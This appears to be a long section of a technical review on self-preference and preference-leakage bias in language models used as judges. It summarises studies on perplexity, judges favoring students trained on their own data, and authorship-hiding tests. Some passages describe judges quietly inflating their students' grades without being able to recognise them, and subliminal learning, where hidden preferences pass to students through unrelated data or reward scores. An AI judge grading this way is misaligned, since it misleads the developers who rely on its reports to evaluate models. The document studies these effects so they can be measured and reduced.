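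Two versions of the same advice to the nurse can have different perplexities. If each word is one token, a judge might give the four words of "Report the error immediately" probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Their product is 0.0256, the fourth root of that (the geometric mean) is 0.4, and the perplexity is 1/0.4 = 2.5. For "Flag the slip promptly", the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. The product is 0.0016, the fourth root is 0.2, and the perplexity is 5. By geometric mean, the judge finds the words of the first version twice as probable. If it grades that version higher because the words are more probable, it is rewarding the wording, since the advice is the same.

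Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference in eight judge models, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

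Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and compared the judges' verdicts with people's. Four of the six judges for which they could calculate perplexity, including two versions of the Vicuna model, favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For these four, the pattern looked similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. Since all six judges found their own answers more predictable on average, the team concluded that self-preference exists because judges prefer familiar text. In additional tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did.

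The evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so the analysis leaves out the judge with the strongest self-preference. Also, oasst-pythia-12b was one of the four judges that favored predictable text more than people did. It slightly underrated its own answers even though they were more predictable to it, so familiarity can't be the only influence on its ratings.

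If familiarity drives the bias, models that write alike should also favor one another's text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports this pattern in data from an earlier project on "AI-AI bias". Models shared a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. The data came from a single pair of companies, so they can't rule out family effects of the size found elsewhere. The paper's review of the wider literature describes self-preference as real but small, variable and due largely to style.

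Perplexity also depends on what the judge has read before the answer. When Ardoin and colleagues included the instructions and the news article, perplexity separated a model's own summaries from human-written ones almost as well as activations did, ranking at least 97% of pairs correctly. Without that context, it did no better than chance for the Llama models, and it was usually wrong for a Mistral model because the human-written summaries were more predictable. A judge normally sees the question, so familiarity could affect its grades, but a developer who measures perplexity on the answers alone may miss this effect.

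### How much of family preference familiarity accounts for

In their study of family preference, Awuni and colleagues recorded the token probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. They averaged the log probability that the judge gave to each token in the first 400 characters of each answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. Text from the judge's own family was therefore about twice as probable per token, with probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25 (perplexities of about 2 and 4).

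They then added this measure to a regression that already accounted for the candidates' strength, style similarity and length. The coefficient for belonging to the judge's family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which reduced the odds advantage of same-family answers from about 35% to about 12%. The remaining effect was statistically significant. A broader measure of similarity, which compared embeddings of the texts from a separate model, did not predict the judges' support.

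The drop does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can change the scale of the other coefficients even when that variable isn't part of the cause. Another property, such as a clear structure that both models learned from similar data, could make an answer easier to predict and better liked. Predictable text may also have qualities that the judge values for good reason. As Awuni and colleagues note, a direct test would change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality fixed.

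Familiarity also doesn't fully explain recognition. The large Llama model could very easily predict famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, but correctly denied writing them. A model can therefore distinguish text it has seen many times from text it would have produced. It is unknown whether judges make the same distinction when they grade. If they do, the bias is narrower than a preference for low perplexity.

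### Judges and similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that judges prefer models whose answers are similar to their own, which points to a different kind of resemblance, in what models get right and wrong. Before adjustment for accuracy, a judge's scores correlated with a model's similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. After adjustment, the remaining effect was larger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

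Judges recognizing their own text can't explain this preference, because it extended to models from other families. The remaining explanations are familiar style and shared belief, which the study could not separate.

In the same paper's experiments on 12 pairs of models, a strong student trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two models had initially differed more. Similarity can thus raise a judge's score while leaving less for the student to learn. Those students were larger than their teachers, so the result may not apply to a small student of a large generator.

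### What each account predicts for a student

If judges favor text because they recognize it as their own, they should give a student extra credit, before or after training, only when they mistake its answer for theirs. Such mistakes are plausible, since the large Llama model claimed a base model's summaries as its own, although judges have largely failed to identify their students' text when researchers asked them to. A developer could ask the judge in a separate prompt whether it wrote each answer, then check whether the extra credit goes mainly to the answers it claims. The developer would need to measure answer quality, since judges also claim good answers that they did not write.

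The familiarity account predicts a bonus whether or not the judge makes that mistake. Training makes the generator's answers more probable to the student, and this usually makes the student's answers more probable to the generator as well. The two are not the same quantity, however. With $p_G$ for the generator's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's, training reduces the first of these averages, while the judge's familiarity with the student depends on the second:

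$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_G}\big[\log p_S(y \mid x)\big] \qquad\qquad -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\big[\log p_G(y \mid x)\big]$$

A low training loss doesn't guarantee that the student's answers are familiar to the generator. For example, a student might write what the generator would write 90% of the time and something very strange the other 10%. It would give each of the generator's answers at least 90% of the probability that the generator does, so its training loss would be at most 0.11 nats per answer above the minimum. But the generator may assign extremely low probability to the strange answers. A developer with access to the generator's probabilities can measure familiarity directly by calculating the generator's perplexity on the student's answers from before and after training.

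If the bonus comes from shared beliefs, it should depend on which views the student learned. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no dilemmas, Goel and colleagues' similarity measure is 0.13 between the generator and the untrained model. It rises to 0.82 after training, mostly because the student has copied 18 of the generator's 20 mistakes. If their correlation extends to moral questions, which they did not test, the generator would overrate the trained student even on answers in an unfamiliar style.

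| Account | When the judge gives the student extra credit | Effect of rewriting the answer but keeping its content |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | When it mistakes the answer for its own | Credit falls if the judge stops claiming the answer |
| Familiarity | When it finds the answer easy to predict | Credit falls if the new wording is harder to predict |
| Shared belief | When the answer repeats its own mistaken views | Credit remains |

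The last two accounts are hard to separate because perplexity depends on content as well as style. A judge that gives too much weight to loyalty will probably assign lower perplexity to "speak to your colleague privately" than to "file a report", even though both are equally plain. Some of the 61% drop could therefore reflect shared views instead of shared wording. In a long moral answer, the first 400 characters might contain only the opening and a summary of the case. Perplexity measured there would mostly reflect style, while perplexity measured over the recommendation would depend more on the judge's views.

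## Experiments that train students on the judge's own data

Familiarity and shared belief would both lead a judge to overrate a student that learned from its text, even though the judge wrote none of the student's answers. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each acting as both generator and judge. All three answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of two students, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each generator's answers. They used versions of the students without instruction training, because that training might have included another model's text.

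Each student had three versions, one per generator. The judges compared the versions in pairs on two benchmarks of general requests, neither of which is about moral reasoning. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions and adjusts for answer length.

### The leakage score

Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that judge $j$ awards to the student of generator $i$. For two models $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

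$$\text{PLS} = \frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \qquad A_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

$A_i$ is the average win rate that the two judges give $i$'s student, so each fraction measures how far a judge rates its own student above that average. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%, both averages are 50%. Each fraction is then (60 − 50)/50, and the score is 20%.

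On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%, so each judge favored its own student. Averaged across the two judges, GPT-4o's student won 45.95% and Gemini's won 54.05%. Each judge rated its own student 9.15 points above that student's average. Dividing this gap by the average gives 19.9% for GPT-4o and 16.9% for Gemini, and the mean of the two is the score, 18.4%.

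When two students are about equally strong and there are no ties, the score is close to the difference between the judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 points here. That difference is the sum of GPT-4o's bias toward its student and Gemini's bias toward its own, so the score alone can't show how much each judge contributes.

| Generators, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
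|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

These scores are averages over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude in a follow-up. Leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was larger on Arena-Hard (28.7% and 37.1% for the two students) than on AlpacaEval (18.4% and 18.6%). Rewording the grading prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students from 28.7% to 38.7% and lowered their AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 16.5%. A Chinese version of the experiment with a different student gave a score of 32.1%.

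For a developer, a score of 27.9% is large. If both judges were equally biased, each added about 14 points to its own student's win rate, so a student no better than its rival would win about 64% of the time. If all the bias came from one judge, that judge's student would win about 78% of the time against an equally good rival. In the opening example, the generator picked the post-training answer four times out of five. Li and colleagues compared two trained students with each other rather than a student with its untrained version, so their figures give only a rough idea of how much of that result could be bias.

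### Why GPT-4o and Llama show almost no leakage

Gemini may account for most of the bias in the main experiment. If each judge had a fixed bias toward its own student, the three Mistral scores without Claude would imply a bias of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. Three annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority vote, the order was the same, with Gemini favoring its own students most and Llama favoring its own least.

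A fixed bias for each judge doesn't explain the Claude results. Claude's bias would have to be about +7 points to explain its score with GPT-4o, but about −8 to explain its score with Gemini. The amount of leakage seems to depend on the combination of models.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar answers. The score measures only how much two judges disagree about the same answers. Each judge may therefore rate the other's student about as highly as its own, and both may still overrate the two students relative to a third model. An outside judge that shares the generator's moral errors hides inflation in the same way.

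### How much the relationship matters

To limit costs, Li and colleagues ran most of their further experiments only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, for which the score was 23.6%. The table shows the results of changing the relationship between judge and generator, or the way the student learned.

| Experiment | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Judge's student wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
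| Judge's student wrote them, for new prompts | 22.3% |
| Judge from the same model series as the generator | 8.9% |
| Judge from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |
| Student learned from the judge's choices between answers | 5.2% |
| Student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt | −2.7% |

In the second and third experiments, a Mistral model trained on output from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new Mistral student, which never saw the original generator's text. The judge preferred this student nearly as strongly as one trained directly on the generator's text. A developer who buys training data from another company may therefore use a judge related to the student without knowing it.

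Using a sibling of the generator as the judge reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. When GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was 8.9%. With GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in design and training data. But the second pair were also weaker judges, and a judge that often chooses at random will show less leakage whatever its relationship to the generator.

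The result for learning from choices also has more than one explanation. The team first fine-tuned the student on text written by people. A generator then picked the better of two existing answers to each prompt, and the student learned from those picks by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Li and colleagues suggest that DPO leads a student to memorize less than ordinary fine-tuning does. But the student also wasn't imitating the generator's writing, since the generator had only chosen between answers. The comparison changed both the training data and the method, so it doesn't show that DPO on a generator's own text would be equally safe.

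Diluting the generator's text reduces leakage gradually. Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples but replaced some of the generator's answers, either with human-written answers or with answers from a mixture of other models. They tested generator shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% and found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Small students tended to show more leakage, though the differences were modest. In the Llama 3 family, the leakage score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Among Qwen-2.5 students, it rose from 31.1% at half a billion to a peak of 35.4% at 3 billion, then fell to 27.9% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model mainly learns features that recur constantly, such as format, while a larger one learns more of the substance. If so, a small student trained on moral dilemmas might copy the layout of a careful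 answer before it learns to weigh the considerations, and the judge that generated its training data would reward that layout.

Public leaderboards may contain some leakage too. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge and includes the Vicuna models, which were trained on text from GPT models. On average, the three Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, where people vote, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. This is weak evidence because it comes from only a few models on a list of about forty.

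### Favoring a student without recognizing it

The judges favored their students' answers but could not identify which answers were their students'. Li and colleagues showed each judge an answer and asked whether it came from a model trained on data the judge had produced. In a second test, they showed two answers and asked which one came from such a model. Guessing would be right half the time in a balanced test.

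| Judge | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

The team also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to name the generator behind each answer. It was right on 82.4% of the answers it hadn't seen, compared with 33% by chance. The students' text therefore contained clear traces of their generators, but the judges did not report them when asked. Gemini, which seems to have favored its students most, did slightly worse than guessing when choosing between two answers.

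A judge can evidently favor its student without being able to identify the student's answer when asked. That rules out the simplest recognition account, in which the judge explicitly identifies its student's answer and rewards it for that reason. An internal signal of authorship could still affect the judge's scores, since models' activations can contain information that is missing from their replies. The comparison with BERT is also uneven, because BERT learned from thousands of labeled answers and the judges had no examples.

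Llama's 29.8% accuracy is too far below 50% to be the result of guessing. Llama could tell the answers apart but tended to identify the wrong one as its own. Models often identify the better text as their own, so Llama may have been picking the stronger student's answer, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from five different teachers, then looked for traces in each student's output that would identify its teacher. Comparing the words that student and teacher used was nearly useless, but grammar was more informative. The team reduced each sentence to its sequence of parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and counted the most common four-part patterns. A simple classifier using these counts identified the right teacher about 50% to 70% of the time,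 compared with 20% by chance.

Perplexity did not reliably identify the teacher, which is some evidence against the familiarity account. If students' text is familiar to their teachers, each teacher should assign unusually low perplexity to its own student's text. On summaries of film reviews, Gemma instead assigned much higher perplexity to text from its own student. The students were GPT-2 models, which are weak by current standards, and their mistakes may have raised perplexity for every teacher, so the result may not hold for newer students.

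### More leakage on subjective questions

Li and colleagues sorted the benchmark questions by subject and calculated a leakage score for each. Leakage was lowest in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and higher in writing and programming. The team also had GPT-4o sort the reasons that judges gave for their verdicts. Leakage was lower when judges cited an objective quality such as completeness, and higher when they cited a subjective one such as fairness. One sentence in the paper links leakage to objective questions instead, but this is almost certainly a slip, because it contradicts the rest of its paragraph, the introduction and the conclusion.

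The "Fairness and Responsibility" category is close to what a grader of moral advice would look for. It covers whether advice is feasible, shows some responsibility, and considers risks and consequences. The pattern makes sense because a plain calculation error can outweigh a judge's preference, while two reasonable pieces of advice leave more room for that preference to affect the grade. This suggests that leakage on moral dilemmas could be at least as large as the averages above.

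That remains an inference, because the questions came from general benchmarks and a judge's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. The division into objective and subjective questions is also loose, since programming counts as subjective even though tests can check much of it. A separate experiment, in which another model rewrote the answers, linked part of the leakage to style and format. However, Li and colleagues did not test whether the extra leakage on subjective questions came from style or from shared views.

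### A coaching model with no detected leakage

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) checked for leakage on a task nearer to moral advice and did not detect any. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 examples in which a dental hygiene student describes a case and a coach gives feedback. The team kept 200 for testing and fine-tuned two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the rest. Five judges then scored each model's feedback on seven criteria, including correctness, relevance and safety. They graded one answer at a time, using a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 for everything except invented claims, which they marked yes or no.

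One judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, came from the generator's family. The team compared its average scores $C$ with the average scores $G$ from GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether the difference grew with the amount of training data:

$$\Delta = (C_{3800} - G_{3800}) - (C_{1000} - G_{1000})$$

A constant difference in leniency between the judges cancels out. If training a student on more Claude-written data made Claude grade it more favorably, $\Delta$ would be positive on criteria where higher is better. The team counted a result as bias only if the 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$ was entirely on the predicted side of zero for both students.

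No criterion met that rule. On correctness, the difference between Claude and GPT grew by 0.109 for the Qwen student but shrank by 0.053 for the Granite student. Of the 14 changes across the two students and seven criteria, nine had intervals that excluded zero. Three of those nine were in the predicted direction and six were in the opposite direction.

The result is weaker evidence against leakage than it may seem, mainly because $\Delta$ can't detect a bias that is already present at 1,000 examples. The smallest training run went through 900 examples three times (the other 100 were for validation), which may be enough to learn a coach's usual format. Li and colleagues also found that leakage rises with the generator's share of the data, and here Claude wrote all the text in every training set. Separating a constant bias from leniency would require students trained on another model's feedback,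 which the experiment didn't include.

Single-answer grading also makes small preferences harder to see. For relevance, following instructions and safety, Claude gave about 90% of the feedback the top score. A slight preference that could decide a pairwise comparison can't raise a score already at the maximum. For correctness and completeness, all five judges were also given Claude's original feedback as a reference answer. That may have led GPT to reward resemblance to Claude too, which would reduce the difference between GPT's and Claude's scores.

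The decision rule reduces the chance of a false alarm but also makes a real effect easier to miss. If the test had a 50% chance of detecting a real change in each student, independently, the rule would detect it only 25% of the time. The intervals for correctness extended about 0.04 on either side, so the test could easily have missed changes smaller than that. The team also trained each version only once, and the intervals don't account for differences between training runs. Such differences might explain why so many changes were significant in the wrong direction.

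DeShong and colleagues acknowledge the limited power and describe their intervals as screening tools that can't establish equivalence. Their result is evidence against a large bias that grows steadily with the amount of Claude's data. It is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding of an 8.9% leakage score for a judge from the generator's own series, because neither their design nor their grading format was well suited to detecting an effect of that size.

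The project also tested for ordinary family preference. A Qwen judge and a Granite judge each scored the two students, with a Gemma model as a neutral comparison. In 14 tests, neither judge significantly favored the student from its own family, and the only significant difference favored the student from the other family. Both students had been imitating Claude, and this may have replaced much of the style they shared with their families.

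### Judges that learned from another model's verdicts

An outside judge may have a hidden connection to the generator if it learned to grade from the generator's verdicts. Developers often train small judges this way because they are cheaper to run than the large model they imitate. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges come to favor the large model's answers.

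The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to compare answers. One learned from GPT-4's verdicts and written feedback, the other from GPT-3.5's verdicts and feedback on the same pairs. Both then judged test pairs in which the worse answer always came from GPT-4, which had been prompted to write answers that were off topic, incomplete or factually wrong.

The judge trained by GPT-4 picked the better answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the judge trained by GPT-3.5 and 32.2% for the original Mistral model. On comparisons with human labels, however, the judge trained by GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the one trained by GPT-3.5, by 70.0% to 69.5% on one benchmark and 58.3% to 56.5% on another. A developer who chose between the two trained judges by their agreement with human labels would therefore pick the one that was worse at rejecting GPT-4's bad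 answers.

The written feedback alone carries some of this bias. In a further experiment, the team kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict, so that the two models' feedback differed only in its explanations. The judge trained by GPT-4 still did worse, with 18.0% accuracy against 23.0%. This gap was smaller than before, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts also add to the bias. On the other training set they tried, however, the gap grew slightly.

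In the examples examined, GPT-4's feedback favored qualities common in its own writing, such as depth and extensive citation, and the trained judges then overlooked that an answer was off topic. The test may exaggerate the bias, because it used answers written to fool judges and even the untrained model scored well below chance. Still, a Mistral judge that learned to grade from GPT-4 is not independent of it. If GPT-4 also wrote a student's moral training data, that judge might reward the student for the same qualities.

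Training can also make a judge appear less biased. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models on general questions and answers, then had them compare summaries of 100 news articles. They measured self-preference as the judge's average preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the Llama summaries minus its average preference for the others. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 after training on Llama's own answers, 0.159 after training on a mixture of models' answers, and −0.013 after training on answers written by people.

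The last figure may reflect a lost ability to distinguish between summaries rather than a lack of bias, because that judge chose summaries from every source, including people, almost exactly half the time. After the same training, the 70-billion-parameter version still clearly preferred model-written summaries, but its self-preference fell from 0.238 to 0.060. Schaffelder and Gatt had no separate measure of the summaries' quality, so some of the original self-preference may have been justified.

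### Traits that leave no visible sign

A student may also pick up a generator's leanings from text that doesn't express them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, a model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student on only the numbers, and it then named cats as its favorite animal more often. A developer who checked every training dilemma for bad advice might therefore miss something that affects the student's views.

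The effect is fragile, at least in the open-weight models that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. It appeared when they fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original parameters unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all of the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose methods are not public.

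*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. Later work has found some transfer between different models when the training prompts cover many subjects. A small student from another family is therefore at less risk of subliminal learning than a model that learns from its own earlier version, as Claude did in the Anthropic project.

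A judge's scores can transmit a trait without any text from the judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented words or numbers, eight attempts at a time. A judge with a hidden preference for a particular animal scored the lists, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In 17 of the 46 usable versions of the experiment, the student's own preference moved toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative probability of two animals' names, and in several cases the animal the student named didn't detectably change. Kim and Choi found no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

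Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and these preferences did show up in the students' answers. If a developer uses the generator's grades as a training reward as well as a measurement, the student could drift toward the judge's preferences with each round of training, and the same judge would be poorly suited to detect the drift.

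## Experiments that hide authorship or rewrite the answers

When a generator overrates its student, the cause may be the name attached to an answer, the way the answer is written or the views it expresses. A developer can easily withhold the name and can have another model rewrite the text. The views are harder to control for because the developer wants to grade them.

### Showing and hiding names

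Most of the self-preference described so far appeared when judges could not see which model wrote each answer. To measure the effect of showing them, Ansari and colleagues took 200 of the 620 questions in their medical study, labeled every answer with its model's name, and had the same judges rank the answers again.

Unexpectedly, judges favored themselves slightly less when they could see which answer was theirs. The average bias was +1.24 places with names hidden and +1.15 with names shown, a difference of 0.09 places (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15), or about 8% of the bias. Seven of the eight judges were less biased with names shown. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most biased, went from +2.98 to +2.90. Only the change for Claude Opus 5, from +0.98 to +0.88, remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eight judges.

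Ansari and colleagues conclude that hiding names addresses very little of the bias. In their data, the bias was slightly larger with names hidden, but this doesn't show that seeing names makes judges fairer. The measure subtracts a judge's ranking of its own answer from the other judges' ranking of it, so it also shrinks if the other judges' ranking moves closer to that judge's. This could happen if a well-known name led all eight judges to rank an answer higher. A label also can't trigger self-preference in a judge that doesn't know its own name.

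False labels are a stronger test because the name and the text then indicate different authors. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each news summary with its source in parentheses, either correctly or with the two names swapped, and asked the judge which summary it preferred. The table gives each judge's average preference for the summary it really wrote, where 0.5 means no preference. XSUM summaries are one sentence long, and CNN/DailyMail summaries are three or four short lines.

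| Judge | Dataset | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When the labels were swapped on XSUM, GPT-4 preferred the other author's summary, which now carried GPT-4's name. On CNN/DailyMail, it kept choosing its own summary under the wrong name. The label may have had less effect there because GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was much stronger to begin with, and because longer summaries give a judge more to respond to.

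On XSUM, a correct label raised GPT-4's self-preference score by only 0.02, while a swapped label lowered it by 0.39. A judge that already treated the unlabeled summary as its own would produce this pattern, because a correct label would add no information. That fits the recognition hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The name "GPT-4" also identifies a strong model, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the judge's own name from a preference for a prestigious one.

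Llama 2's preference for its own summaries rose sharply when author labels were added, whether or not the labels were correct. The names therefore can't explain the increase, which probably came from the change to the prompt. This small model was very sensitive to presentation and reversed 89% of its verdicts when the order of the summaries changed.

Some recent models seem to respond less to authorship labels. Anthropic has tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. The bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 testing report (system card) for Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. *The Quiet Bundling*, a study of two coding agents, randomly attributed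 25 pieces of Python code to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, a human programmer or nobody. The agents did not rate code more favorably when the label credited their own company's model.

These tests measure only the effect of the label. A judge could ignore every label and still prefer its own prose.

Blinding is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort, and GPT-4's XSUM verdicts show that a name can sometimes decide the outcome. In a before-and-after test, the developer should also hide which answer came from the trained version, since that label may lead the judge to rate the answer higher. The developer should also remove any phrases in the answers that name a model or its maker. Nobody in these studies told a judge that an answer came from a model trained on the judge's own text, so the effect of that label is unknown.

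### Two words replaced by synonyms

Panickssery and colleagues proposed paraphrasing answers to test whether a judge favors a particular answer because it recognizes that answer. Mahbub and Feng ran an experiment of this kind in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*.

Mahbub and Feng used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 as judges. Each model first answered 2,086 four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging 4,200 words, and gave a short reason for each answer. A judge then read the passage, the question and two models' answers, and chose the one it judged correct, seeing each pair in both orders. Mahbub and Feng dropped verdicts that changed with the order and pairs in which the answers were equally good, so every remaining verdict was either right or wrong.

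The more capable judges overrated themselves, while the weaker models underrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but should have won 66% according to the answer key. It was a more accurate judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate than either Llama 4 model when its own answer was wrong.

The method for hiding authorship came from research on detecting machine-written text. A small edit tends to change a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for other models, so a judge might stop recognizing its own answer after a very slight edit. Mahbub and Feng had Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the five judges, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. They left the rival's answer unchanged. When choosing the words, Llama avoided common function words and words from the question. In advice about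 the nurse, "the patient deserves a prompt explanation" might become "the patient merits a swift explanation".

After the change, the judges were less likely to identify the altered answer as their own or to prefer it when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng found the same pattern in four more judges, whose percentages are in the table. The middle columns show how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one, and the last two show how often it correctly identified its own answer.

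| Judge | Chose own wrong answer: original | Two words replaced | Identified own answer: original | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2 | 66.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7 | 68.6 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The two-word edit lowered harmful self-preference by 3 to 7 percentage points, a large effect for such a small change, but most of the bias remained. The figures fit the recognition hypothesis less well than the overall pattern suggests. Mistral-Small had the largest fall in harmful self-preference, yet it almost never identified its own answer before the edit, and the edit lowered its recognition by only about one point, so something other than explicit recognition must have changed its verdicts.

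Familiarity could explain the result. The edit was chosen because it makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so a judge that rewards predictable text would score it lower even without recognizing the author. The experiment shows that small features of wording affect self-preference, but not whether they do so through recognition or familiarity.

### Did the new words make the answer worse?

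A clumsy synonym could lower an answer's quality, and a judge would then be right to like it less. To test this, Mahbub and Feng had each judge compare pairs of answers by two other models, before and after the same kind of edit. If the edit had damaged the answers, these verdicts should have changed as much as those in which the judge evaluated its own answer. Every judge's preferences changed significantly more when the altered answer was its own.

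The team also hired 30 people to compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers, without telling them which was which. Five people judged each pair, and the 2,500 judgments showed no detectable preference. If the judgments were independent, that many would be enough to detect a preference of about 52 to 48, so the edits probably did little harm to quality.

An edit can produce a misleading improvement even if it doesn't change an answer's quality. Anything that makes a judge less likely to pick its own answer will make its verdicts more accurate when that answer is wrong and less accurate when it is right. An appendix therefore reports accuracy over both kinds of pairs. Accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 for Llama-4-Maverick, two of the more capable judges in the main experiment.

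Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with computer programs, where they could verify that a rewrite kept the meaning. Qwen3-Coder-480B changed the style of incorrect programs that two Llama judges had written, and the researchers kept the 98% of rewrites that gave the same output as the original on every test case. Across 12 combinations of a judge and a rival model, the judge's accuracy rose in eight and stayed the same in four. Llama-3.3-70B correctly preferred GPT-4o's program 50% of the time after the rewrite, up from 39%. Some combinations seem to include only a handful of programs, so the individual figures are rough. Recognition again explains only part of the result, because Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 rose from 23% to 55% while its ability to identify its own program hardly changed.

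### When the judge paraphrases its rival

If a slight change in wording reduces self-preference, removing every difference in style should reduce it more. Mahbub and Feng tried to do this by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer while keeping its meaning, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style.

Contrary to Mahbub and Feng's expectations, judges identified their own answers more often than before and were more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief, meaning that without stylistic differences to go on, a judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is usually its own.

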